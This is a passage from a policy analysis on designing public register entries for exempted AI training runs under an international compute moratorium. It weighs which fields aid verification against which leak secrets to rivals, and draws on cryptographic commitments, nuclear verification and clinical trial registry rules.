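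A dishonest developer would be more likely to omit a source than to invent one, and outsiders could not see what was missing. An engineer could, but she would need only a short list of broad data types to notice that a medical model was learning from software code when it should not be. Rivals would gain much more from the named sources, because a good dataset gives a company an advantage if its competitors do not know it exists. Copyright holders have a legitimate interest in the list of sources, but a separate duty to answer their inquiries would serve them better than an entry in a register of exemptions.

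### Chips, utilisation and security measures

Naming the chip type would let outsiders check an entry against sales records and export rules. An entry listing chips the country could not legally import would suggest smuggling, but smuggling is not an abuse of the exemption, and the capacity in H100-equivalents already accounts for each chip's speed. Naming the chip type would usually tell rivals little, because companies often announce large purchases, although a developer using its own unreleased chip would reveal more.

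Utilisation is harder to dismiss, since every estimate of a site's output depends on it. But a developer could hide a second run by understating it. The site discussed earlier has 20,000 H100-equivalents and a 30-day exemption with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, a run up to that ceiling takes about 17 days. If the developer claimed 20%, the same run would appear to need all 30 days, which would conceal up to 8 × 10^24 FLOP of other training. An engineer at the site might know the figure was false, but outsiders would not.

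An accurate utilisation figure would help rivals. Suppose the developer reported 50% and a competitor with 20,000 chips was achieving 35%. The competitor would learn that better engineering could increase its output by 43%, the equivalent of about 8,600 extra chips. At Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s, those chips would cost around $270 million. It would be better for the register's rules to set one or two standard utilisation rates for public calculations than for each developer to report its own.

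The argument for publishing security measures is that a thief who copied an exempted model would have a powerful system outside anyone's control. Belfield adds that publishing high standards could encourage other companies to match them. Some companies have stated their level on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The highest level requires tighter limits on access to hardware and software and more staff vetting.

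Details such as the layout of access controls would help attackers, and outsiders could not check them without attempting a break-in. In a short register, even the RAND levels would show a thief which developer to target first if eleven were at level 4 and one was at level 3. The granting body could instead set a minimum level and publish only that an auditor had confirmed the developer met it. Readers would then know that someone had checked the security, but not whether the developer was abusing its exemption.

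### How fields leak in combination

A field that looks harmless alone may let a rival complete a calculation. Coe and Vaynman note that a state's voluntary reports may allow unintended inferences about information it has not disclosed. Here the risk comes from the two formulas for training compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture, because anyone who knows all but one of the numbers in a formula can work out the missing one. Leaving utilisation out of an entry would therefore not keep it secret. If the register stated that 20,000 H100-equivalents had performed 10^25 FLOP in 17 days, a rival could calculate that utilisation was about 34%.

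Bands make the calculation less precise, but they protect a secret less from an expert than from a general reader. If the register gave capacity as between 20,000 and 40,000 and compute used as between half and all of the 10^25 ceiling, utilisation could be anywhere from 9% to 34%. But a rival with experience of large runs might know that competent developers rarely fall below 25%, and could narrow the range to 25–34%.

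Compute and test scores are a more damaging combination. Suppose a developer's model matches a rival's score with 10^25 FLOP, and the rival needed 4 × 10^25. The rival learns that a fourfold saving is possible. To convert the saving into time, it can ask how long the industry would normally take to become four times more efficient:

years = log 4 ÷ log (annual gain)

If algorithms improve threefold each year, the answer is about 15 months. If they improve sixfold, it is about nine months. The rival would not know how the developer had done it, but it would know that a better method existed and that the search was worth funding. The comparison could also mislead the rival, for example if the developer had trained its model on a stronger model's output.

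With a band of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the same comparison gives a saving of 0.4 to 4 times. At 0.4 times, the developer would have used two and a half times as much computation as the rival, so the rival would learn very little.

That solution doesn't work if the register also publishes the compute ceiling. If the ceiling was 10^25, a rival who believes the developer obeyed it can infer a saving of at least fourfold, whatever band the register uses for the actual amount. A band of half to all of the ceiling would put the saving between four and eight times. The earlier argument that such a band reveals little to a rival holds only if the rival has no comparable score.

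Blurring the score is therefore more effective than blurring the computation. If an entry says only that the model stayed below a threshold, the rival can't tell whether the two models are equally good. But if the model is on public sale, the rival can run the test itself, and the register's design can't prevent the comparison. The granting body could set a higher ceiling, since a ceiling of 2 × 10^25 would reveal only a saving of at least twofold, but this would also give a dishonest developer twice as much room. For released models, some leakage seems unavoidable if the ceiling is public.

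### Anonymous entries, totals and repeated updates

Leaving out the developer's name would do little to hide it from rivals, because very few organisations could be behind each entry. A competitor would know which companies had access to medical scans, enough chips in a particular city and a team hiring for such a project, and might identify the hospital group within minutes. The readers who most need the register, such as a foreign journalist or a citizen worried about favouritism, might never identify it and would be unable to tell which exemptions had the same owner.

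Totals have a similar weakness. Suppose the register published only the total computation for each purpose, and two companies had medical exemptions. Each could subtract its own amount to find the other's. For this reason, statistical offices often withhold totals that cover fewer than three firms. Even with three, two companies could pool their figures to find the third's. If a fourth joined the next month and the others' figures did not change, the increase in the total would be the newcomer's amount.

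Rivals can also calculate a run's compute from the change in a developer's cumulative total. If the total rose from 14 × 10^24 to 23 × 10^24 FLOP after a run, that run used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, however vague its own entry was. The register should therefore publish cumulative totals as broad shares of their ceilings, like the amounts for single runs.

Frequent updates can undo rounding even if every update is vague. Suppose the 17-day run has a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, and each day the register states whether the developer has used more than half of it. The answer changes from no to yes on the ninth day. A rival can then calculate:

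1. The run passed 5 × 10^24 FLOP after between eight and nine days.
2. It therefore averaged between 5.6 × 10^23 and 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP a day.
3. At that rate, 17 days would give between 9.4 × 10^24 and 10.6 × 10^24 FLOP.
4. The developer stayed within the ceiling, so the total was between 9.4 × 10^24 and 10^25.

The final band alone would have left the total uncertain by a factor of two, but the daily updates reduce the uncertainty to about 6%. The rival must assume that training ran at a steady rate, which is roughly true of pre-training. Publishing the band once, after the run ends, would avoid the problem. The developer should still report an overrun immediately.

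Adding random errors to the published figures would not be a reliable alternative. If the register's operator added a new error each time it republished the same figure, a rival could average the versions, and 16 of them would cut the typical error to a quarter of its size. To prevent this, the operator would have to choose the error once and keep it.

Inspectors' yes-or-no statements can also reveal secrets when combined. A single test that reports only a pass or a fail, as Baker and colleagues suggest, gives little opportunity to extract secrets, but ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify one value among 1,024. The granting body should therefore fix the questions before the run, and inspectors should publish answers to new ones only with its approval.

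### Cryptographic commitments

A developer can promise not to alter a confidential file without showing it to anyone. It does this with a cryptographic commitment, the kind of code that an evaluator could publish for its secret test questions. In a register, it would work like this:

1. Before training, the developer writes a file with everything too sensitive to publish, such as the architecture, the code, the detailed data sources and the planned utilisation.
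2. It adds a long random number to the file.
3. It puts the result through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a document of any length into a short code, often of 256 bits.
4. The register publishes the code and the date.
5. Later, an inspector reads the file and the random number at the developer's site, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published code.

A hash function always gives the same code for the same file, and changing one letter gives a very different code. For a sound 256-bit function, finding a file that matches a given code by trial and error would take about 2^256 attempts, and finding any two files with the same code would take about 2^128, so neither is feasible. If the codes match, the inspector can be confident that the developer has not rewritten the file since the register published the code.

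The random number is necessary because a rival could otherwise guess short or predictable content. Suppose the file contained only a planned total between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, to two significant figures. A laptop could calculate the codes for all of the roughly 180 possible values almost instantly and see which one matched. With a 256-bit random number in the file, the rival would also have to guess that number, so it could not test any of the 180 values. The developer must keep the random number secret until the inspection and not lose it.

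The best-developed example of this method comes from nuclear disarmament. Glaser and Philippe (2017) proposed it in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* because most states were reluctant to declare their warheads at all. Philippe, Glaser and Felten later applied it to North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. American negotiators wanted a complete list of nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that it would become a target list if the talks failed.

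Under their proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list of sites at the start and reveal it one site at a time. A grid divides the country into 151,200 points. For each point, North Korea makes a separate commitment, a code that stands for either the details of a site or the statement that there is none. It hashes these codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one code remains, and publishes only that one. To reveal a site, it shows the site's details and the few codes needed to recalculate the published one, and the inspectors learn nothing about the other points. It can also withhold the number of warheads at a site until just before an inspection.

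An exempted developer could divide its file in the same way, so that an inspector investigating the training data could read that part without seeing the code. The grid would also help if someone suspected that a run was using an undeclared data centre. An inspector could ask the developer to prove whether its original list included that location, and would not see the other sites.

Philippe and colleagues add a random number chosen by the inspectors, which shows that the other side made the commitment after receiving the number. They also suggest including the previous code in each new one, which binds a state to its whole series of declarations. A developer that did the same when it amended its plans during training could not pretend that the latest version was the original. Each side may distrust the hash function. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*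 mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency had weakened two American encryption standards. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining functions chosen by each side, so that the result is secure if either function is.

A commitment would suit the MIRI draft's rules, which bar inspectors from taking data away. Without a copy, inspectors might struggle to show on a second visit that a file had changed, but the public code would let them check. It could also help an employee who leaked the file and its random number, since anyone could use the code to confirm that the file was genuine. These uses are inferences and do not appear in the nuclear proposals.

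However, a commitment cannot show that the file is true. A false file produces a valid code, and so does one that omits a second training run. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to check each revealed site, and on challenge inspections to look for sites missing from the list. A commitment also cannot force the developer to open the file, so the exemption should treat a refusal or a lost random number as a breach. A developer that could publish several codes for one run might later open whichever file was most convenient, so the register would have to accept only one original code for each run and keep it visible.

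Inspectors of an exempted run could use public random numbers to choose which parts of the file to open, so that neither side could steer the selection. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a state that declares some of its missile silos empty and uses this method to decide which ones to show to satellites. If two of a file's twenty parts were false, opening five at random would include at least one of them about 45% of the time, and opening ten would do so about 76% of the time, though the inspectors would still have to recognise that the part was false.

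Combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data, could reveal even less. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses this combination. A developer might use such a proof to show that its three runs together stayed within its ceiling, without disclosing the total for any run. But the proof would concern the totals in the developer's file, and someone would still have to check those against the chips.

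### A ranking of the fields

The ranking below is a judgement based on the reasoning above, not a published finding. Each field's verification value is its value to the outsider best placed to check it, who is often an employee. The table starts with the fields that offer the most verification value for the least leakage, and fields with the same two ratings are tied.

| Field | Verification value | Leakage | Main reason |
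|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and controlling owner | High | Low | Links exemptions held through subsidiaries |
| Compute ceiling | High | Low | Fixes a limit in advance; reveals more if the model's exact score is public |
| Cumulative totals, as broad shares of their ceilings | High | Low | Exposes one model divided into several runs |
| Exact version of the parent model | High | Low | Employees can contradict a false answer |
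| Permitted uses | High | Low | Customers and competitors can notice any other use |
| Start, expiry and renewal dates | High | Medium | Employees can recognise late training; rivals can infer release plans |
| Complete list of sites, by municipality and code | High | Medium | Exposes undeclared sites; shows how the developer divides its work |
| Permanent run number | Medium | Low | Connects evidence and reveals gaps in the list |
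| Site operator and responsible state | Medium | Low | Shows whom to question |
| Granting body, decision date and possible vetoes | Medium | Low | Helps readers look for favouritism |
| Purpose category and broad data types | Medium | Low | Engineers can notice a gross mismatch |
| Evaluator and tests, named in advance | Medium | Low | Prevents the developer from choosing tests afterwards |
| Threshold result, with its method | Medium | Low | Shows only which side of a line the model is on |
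| Fate of the finished model | Medium | Low | Outsiders can check deployment but not deletion |
| Commitment to the confidential file | Medium | Low | Fixes the file for inspectors but does not prove it true |
| Deliverable and its date | Medium | Medium | Users can look for the product, and so can rivals |
| Compute used, as a share of the ceiling | Medium | Medium | Engineers can check it; rivals can combine it with scores |
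| Installed capacity, in a band | Medium | Medium | Limits what the site could have trained; helps rivals estimate costs |
| Chip type | Low | Low | Adds little to the capacity figure |
| Confirmation of minimum security | Low | Low | Reassures the public about theft but not about abuse |
| Exact building address during the run | Medium | High | Helps satellite analysts and saboteurs |
| Exact evaluation score | Medium | High | Outsiders can repeat the test on a released model; shows efficiency when combined with compute |
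| Exact utilisation | Low | Medium | Outsiders cannot contradict a false figure |
| Exact compute used | Low | High | The developer supplies the total; rivals can calculate data or efficiency |
| Architecture | Low | High | Outsiders cannot check a private model; saves rivals failed experiments |
| Detailed data sources | Low | High | A dishonest developer can omit a source; rivals can obtain the same data |
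| Details of security measures | Low | High | Helps attackers |
| Training code and methods | Low | High | Outsiders cannot confirm that the code ran; spreads methods the moratorium restricts |

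## What would a minimum entry contain, and which abuses would it catch?

A minimum entry needs fields that expose abuse with little burden on the developer, and publishing rules that stop anyone from changing those fields quietly. Nobody appears to have published a design for such an entry. The entry below and the test of it are inferences from the earlier arguments and from registers in other domains.

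The shortest precedent is the public register of the Stockholm Convention, a treaty that restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. According to the Convention's *Specific Exemptions and Acceptable Purposes*, the register must list the types of exemption, the countries that hold them and the expiry dates. Three items are enough there because each exemption belongs to a country. But a country could have twenty exempted training runs and abuse only one, so an AI entry has to identify the run, the people responsible for it and its limits.

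### A model entry for one invented run

The table shows how the hospital group's entry might look on 1 July 2028, after training and testing but before any hospital uses the model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Run number | 31 |
| 2. Responsible state and granting body | Germany; Coalition Technical Body, decision of 14 February 2028, which the United States or China could have vetoed |
| 3. Developer and controlling owner | Hospital Group Imaging, controlled by the hospital group |
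| 4. Site operator and municipality | A named cloud company; Frankfurt am Main, site code 12; no other sites |
| 5. Dates | In force from 3 April 2028; trained from 5 April to 8 May; expiry 28 May |
| 6. Compute ceiling | 3 × 10^24 FLOP for this model and its ancestors; the owner has used less than half of its total ceiling of 9 × 10^24 |
| 7. Chips assigned and compute used | 1,500 to 3,000 H100-equivalents; between half and the whole of the ceiling |
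| 8. Parent model | None |
| 9. Purpose, data types and deliverable | Medical technology; scans and radiologists' reports; a model that reads chest scans, in use at four hospitals by 1 November 2028 (originally 1 September) |
| 10. Evaluator, thresholds and results | A named university laboratory with six weeks' access; ability to write software: not met |
| 11. Permitted uses and fate of the model | Reading scans in the group's own hospitals; deployment planned |
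| 12. Status and history | Training ended; one amendment, dated 2 May, moving the deliverable because a clinical partner withdrew |
| 13. Commitment to the confidential file | Code published on 3 April 2028 |

The ceiling is an exact figure because a range would make the limit unclear. Field 7 provides a second number to compare with the ceiling, as catch figures did for whales and stock figures did for methyl bromide.

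Field 10, which gives the laboratory's six weeks, is based on Belfield's suggestion to disclose how much time and support evaluators will have. He thinks companies are unlikely to object, since they already publish similar information after training. A reader who saw that an evaluator had only three days would know to give a "not met" less weight.

The commitment has the weakest case for inclusion, because outsiders can't check the file behind it. But it takes up only one line, reveals nothing, and could help an employee show that a leaked file was genuine.

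Fields 6 and 7 also need one counting rule. Scher and colleagues count operations in the format the chips use or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher. A developer that trained in an 8-bit format could therefore not halve its total by converting it to 16-bit.

### Publication before training starts

If an entry is published only after the run, employees have nothing to compare with the training they see under way. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) examined 176 medical trials, submitted between 2019 and 2021, that had not been properly registered in advance. Of these, 146 were registered late, with a median delay of 193 days, more than five times the length of the hospital group's run. When the journal asked about timing, 60 of the 72 researchers with late-registered trials who answered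 wrongly claimed to have registered on time. The journal's editors had picked out these trials as doubtful, so the figures don't measure how common late registration is.

The simplest remedy is for the exemption to take effect only when the entry appears. Under that rule, the hospital group could not have trained legally on 2 April, because its exemption would not have taken effect until the next day.

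A grace period for registration would defeat the rule. US law lets researchers register certain clinical trials up to 21 days after the first patient enrolls, and the same allowance would cover more than 60% of a 34-day training run. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* identified 39 trials of COVID-19 treatments that researchers had registered late, 16 of them within 30 days. A month's delay might matter little in a year-long trial, but it would leave the 34-day run unregistered for most of its length.

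In the same investigation, 109 trials counted as registered on time, but 25 of them qualified only by the date the researchers submitted the record, because their official registration date was too late. An AI register should therefore show when the developer submitted its application as well as when the entry appeared. Readers could then also see whether the granting body processed some companies' applications faster than others'.

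An entry could be late through no fault of the developer if the compute limit fell during a legal run, which would then need an exemption. In the MIRI draft, the Director-General can lower a limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The register should accept an entry that is late for this reason and mark it "in progress when the limit changed". It should publish every other late entry too, marked "late", because rejecting them would leave outsiders with even less information.

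### No deletion, and dated amendments

The World Health Organization (WHO) requires the medical registries in its network to keep every trial they have registered, and WHO's *Registry criteria* (2009) also calls for a public audit trail of changes. Those rules are necessary, but research on the audit trails suggests they are not sufficient.

*Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* (Holst and Carlisle, 2024) examined the edit histories of 11,908 trials registered on the American site ClinicalTrials.gov in 2015. In 235 of them (2.0%), researchers had registered after the trial began and later changed the start date, so that they appeared to have registered in time. In 158 of the 235, they made the change after the trial had ended. Of the papers published on 113 of the 235 trials, none mentioned that the start date had changed, and 12 claimed that the researchers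 had registered in advance.

Holst and Carlisle had no evidence that anyone did this deliberately, and some edits may have corrected mistakes. But among trials registered late, the new start dates tended to be later than the old ones, particularly just after the registration date, which would satisfy the rule. Blanco and colleagues avoided the problem by taking start dates from the researchers' manuscripts instead of the registries.

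The history was public throughout, but few people would have read it. A trial had 6.5 versions on average and one had 180, and ClinicalTrials.gov provided no tool for downloading past versions in bulk, so the researchers relied on a program developed for the project. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, checked 292 German trials and found that researchers had changed the main outcome of 161 at some point. In 41 of these, a quarter, the latest entry matched the published paper and only the history revealed the change. The papers disclosed two of the changes.

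An AI register should therefore show each field's original value beside the current one, as field 9 does with the deliverable, and let anyone download the full history. Each amendment should have a date and a reason and apply only from that date. Only the granting body should be able to amend the ceiling, the expiry date or the thresholds. The developer could amend the other fields. Once training starts, however, the parent model should be changed only to correct an error, and the correction should stay visible.

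In the MIRI draft, the technical body approves a set of small modifications to the training procedure in advance, and the developer reports them as it makes them. The register would need to show these only if they changed a public field. The technical body can also order a run, or a whole class of runs, to pause if it sees worrying behaviour. The status field should show whether the technical body or the developer decided on a pause.

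Developers would have to update entries when specific events occur, rather than at regular intervals. WHO's standards, as quoted by TranspariMED (2018), which campaigns for open medical research, recommend updating trial records at least once a year. McKernon and colleagues would have AI developers review their entries twice a year. Both intervals are longer than the hospital group's whole registered period. The developer should report the start and end of training within three days, and the compute used and the test results by a date fixed in the entry. Annual confirmation is enough once the model is in use or sealed.

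The Stockholm Convention's procedure for extending exemptions, which normally expire after five years, is worth copying in part. The convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* requires staff to circulate a report on each request to governments and observers at least three months before the meeting that decides on it, and the decision must come before the exemption expires. According to the convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*, only one country, South Korea, has used the process. That may mean the procedure discourages weak requests, or only that countries found substitutes for the chemicals. Three months' notice would be too long for an eight-week exemption, but a week's public notice would be feasible, and training should stop if the exemption expires without a decision.

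### One format for all states

The hospital group's owner could hold exemptions in Germany, Canada and Singapore. A reader can add up the exemptions' ceilings only if all three governments count the same operations and name owners the same way. WHO faced a similar problem with national clinical trial registries. It requires them to collect a common data set, send it in English to a central database and prevent anyone from registering a trial twice in the same registry. It also links the records of trials that appear in several registries. The data set has grown from 20 items to 24, so an AI entry should show which version of the format it follows.

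An optional form would probably not be enough. UNOOSA offers states a model form for registering satellites, but states still disagree about who should complete it. According to UNOOSA, some decline to register objects they launched for foreign customers, while others register them on the customers' behalf. The AI register's form should be compulsory and make one state responsible for each run.

Register entries could use the same format whatever compute limit governments chose, but they would be easier to check under a higher limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which forbid training above a set limit. Scher and colleagues propose 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10^25, and the other two propose 10^27. The hospital group would need an exemption only under the 10^24 limit. Under the 10^27 limit, the smallest exempted run would need about 600,000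 H100s running for eight weeks at 35% utilisation, and roughly 840 MW of power. Satellite analysts could learn a good deal about a site that size, but very little about 2,000 chips in Frankfurt.

### The entry against each abuse

The table takes the seven abuses in turn and assumes that all the rules above are in force.

| Abuse | Who would notice first | What they would see | How soon | Innocent explanation |
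|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the ceiling | An engineer with access to the job records | The total passes 3 × 10^24 FLOP with no new ceiling | The same day | The engineer counted something that the rules leave out |
| Dividing one run into several | Any reader | A later entry has the same owner and names run 31's model as its parent | When the later entry appears | The granting body knew of the second stage and approved it |
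| Using the site for an unregistered run | A technician at site 12 | A large training job continues after 8 May, or uses other chips | Days | A customer is training a legal model below the limit |
| Drifting from the purpose | Engineers who handle the data | Large amounts of software code in the training data | Days or weeks | The code is on the same storage system but belongs to another project |
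| Renewing without end | Any reader | A third expiry date | The day of the renewal | The hardware kept failing |
| Putting the model to a forbidden use | A doctor, customer or competitor | The model is in use outside the group's hospitals | Months or years | Someone stole the model |
| Granting exemptions to favoured firms | A researcher comparing many entries | One owner has far more exemptions than similar applicants, or gets them faster | A year or more | That owner applied more often or had better projects |

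Outside readers could detect three of the seven abuses without an insider's help, but they could detect a divided run only if the developer told the truth about the parent model. If the hospital group continued training the model from run 31 and entered "none" as its parent, the later entry would look like a new project. An engineer who loaded the old model's parameters would know on the first day that it was not. The owner's cumulative total would still rise, so to hide the whole scheme the developer would also have to lie about its ownership.

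An overrun can also be an honest mistake. Suppose the group had abandoned one attempt after 4 × 10^23 FLOP and then completed the model with 2.7 × 10^24. Its report on the finished model would show a total below the ceiling, but a rule that counts failed attempts would put the run at 3.1 × 10^24, above the ceiling. The engineer would have found a real discrepancy, and the entry would be wrong. If the counting rule is clear, she and an inspector should get the same answer, so the rule matters more here than the precision of the published figure.

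A data-centre technician can give good evidence only if she knows which chips the run was supposed to use and which customer is using them now. In a data centre with many tenants, she may not know what another customer is training or whether the run exceeds the limit. The register entry gives her a reason to ask her employer, or to tell a journalist that site 12 is still running the same customer's job.

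Favouritism takes the longest to notice because a small number of exemptions can be unevenly distributed by chance. If ten equally deserving companies each had the same chance of receiving any given exemption, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one held three or more after ten exemptions. After forty, the chance that any of them held ten or more would be only about 5%. A researcher who saw one owner receive ten of forty exemptions could reasonably ask for an explanation, but three out of ten would be little evidence of favouritism. Real applicants are not equally deserving, and the entries do not show which companies were refused. A refused company could disclose this itself by publishing its application number.

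### What the entry would miss

A run at an unknown site has no entry to check it against. If someone finds the run, the missing entry matters legally under the MIRI draft, which assumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. A government that discovers such a run on its territory must report it and stop it. But an engineer who found no entry could not tell at first whether the run was illegal, because legal runs below 10^24 FLOP have no entry either. A run on 2,000 H100s at half their rated speed would take about 12 days to pass that limit.

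Barnett describes a threshold regime that relies on hardware monitoring and international verification for this, and the register could not replace them. He adds that if anyone had already created catastrophically dangerous systems, governments would also need to monitor inference, meaning the use of finished models, even on small clusters. The register has fields for what a developer may do with its model, but it would not record what the model did from day to day.

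The public could also miss a run that used spare capacity to exceed its ceiling, because nothing visible from outside Frankfurt would conflict with the entry. At half speed, 2,000 H100s running for the whole 56 days would perform 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 60% more than the hospital group's ceiling. An outsider who knew only the published band would have to allow for 3,000 chips, and therefore for 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

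The exemption could end when the developer reports that training is over, even if the expiry date is later. In the hypothetical run, this would remove the last 20 days of the exemption, during which the chips could have performed another 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the MIRI draft's limit for an ordinary run. However, an honest developer that found a fault on 10 May would have to ask permission to resume. The change would not help with an overrun before 8 May.

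Capability gains made under a safety label are even harder to catch. Suppose a company with an exemption for a deliberately flawed test model stays within the ceiling, publishes the evaluators' report and seals the model. All thirteen fields are correct, but its engineers have learned which data mixture and training settings work best at that scale. They can use that knowledge in the company's next exempted run or in runs too small to need an exemption. A reader might notice that one owner had unusually many safety exemptions, but an unusually conscientious company would also have many.

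### Five fields, thirteen fields or all of Belfield's items

A government worried about paperwork or secrets might prefer five fields: developer, state, dates, ceiling and purpose. Campaigners might want to publish all eight items on Belfield's list, though Belfield himself would share some details only with trusted governments. For this comparison, all three versions name the developer and follow the same rules on timing and amendments.

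| Abuse | Five fields | Thirteen fields | All of Belfield's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the ceiling | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers, but the figure is an estimate and not a limit |
| Dividing one run | Readers, if the developer uses one name | Readers, unless the parent or owner is false | Readers, if the developer uses one name |
| Unregistered run at the site | Staff who know the customer's name | Staff who know the site code or the customer | Staff and, for large sites, satellite analysts |
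| Drifting from the purpose | Engineers, if the purpose is specific | Engineers and later users | Engineers, from the description of the data |
| Renewing without end | Readers | Readers | Readers |
| Forbidden use | Hardly anyone | Doctors, customers and competitors | Hardly anyone |
| Favouritism | Readers, unless the owner uses subsidiaries | Readers, after enough entries | Readers, but with no granting body to question |

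The five-field version would reveal to rivals only what they can infer from the dates and the ceiling, and it would still expose endless renewal. Its main gap is that it can miss a run divided into parts. Adding the controlling owner and the parent model would close much of that gap with almost no burden on most developers, so negotiators should add these two fields first. Permitted uses should come next, because they allow people with no technical knowledge to notice a breach. The municipality and site code would help technicians but reveal something about where the developer works. The remaining fields would help less, and some, such as the chip band and the deliverable date, would give rivals more information.

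The publishing rules matter more than some of these fields. An entry with only five fields would show readers how often the expiry date had moved if it kept a complete history, whereas the developer could erase that record from a thirteen-field entry it was able to overwrite. McKernon and colleagues' public portal would contain less than either entry, since it would only confirm whether a developer had registered a model. A technician who looked up the hospital group there would learn that it had registered a model, but not when the run should have ended.

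Belfield's list was designed for companies preparing to release commercial models, so it omits the model entry's fields for parent model, permitted uses and final compute total. It adds the cluster's location, energy source and computing power, which would help satellite analysts, and the model's expected capability, which readers could compare with the result. It also covers the company's security measures and its plan for monitoring risks during training, although Belfield warns that the plan could reveal weaknesses to attackers.

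Publishing the dataset's size alongside the computation would also let rivals use the formula for pre-training compute to work out how many parameters a private model uses for each token. Belfield wants readers to be able to compare the two figures, but a careful cheat could pass that consistency check, so the dataset's size belongs in the confidential file.
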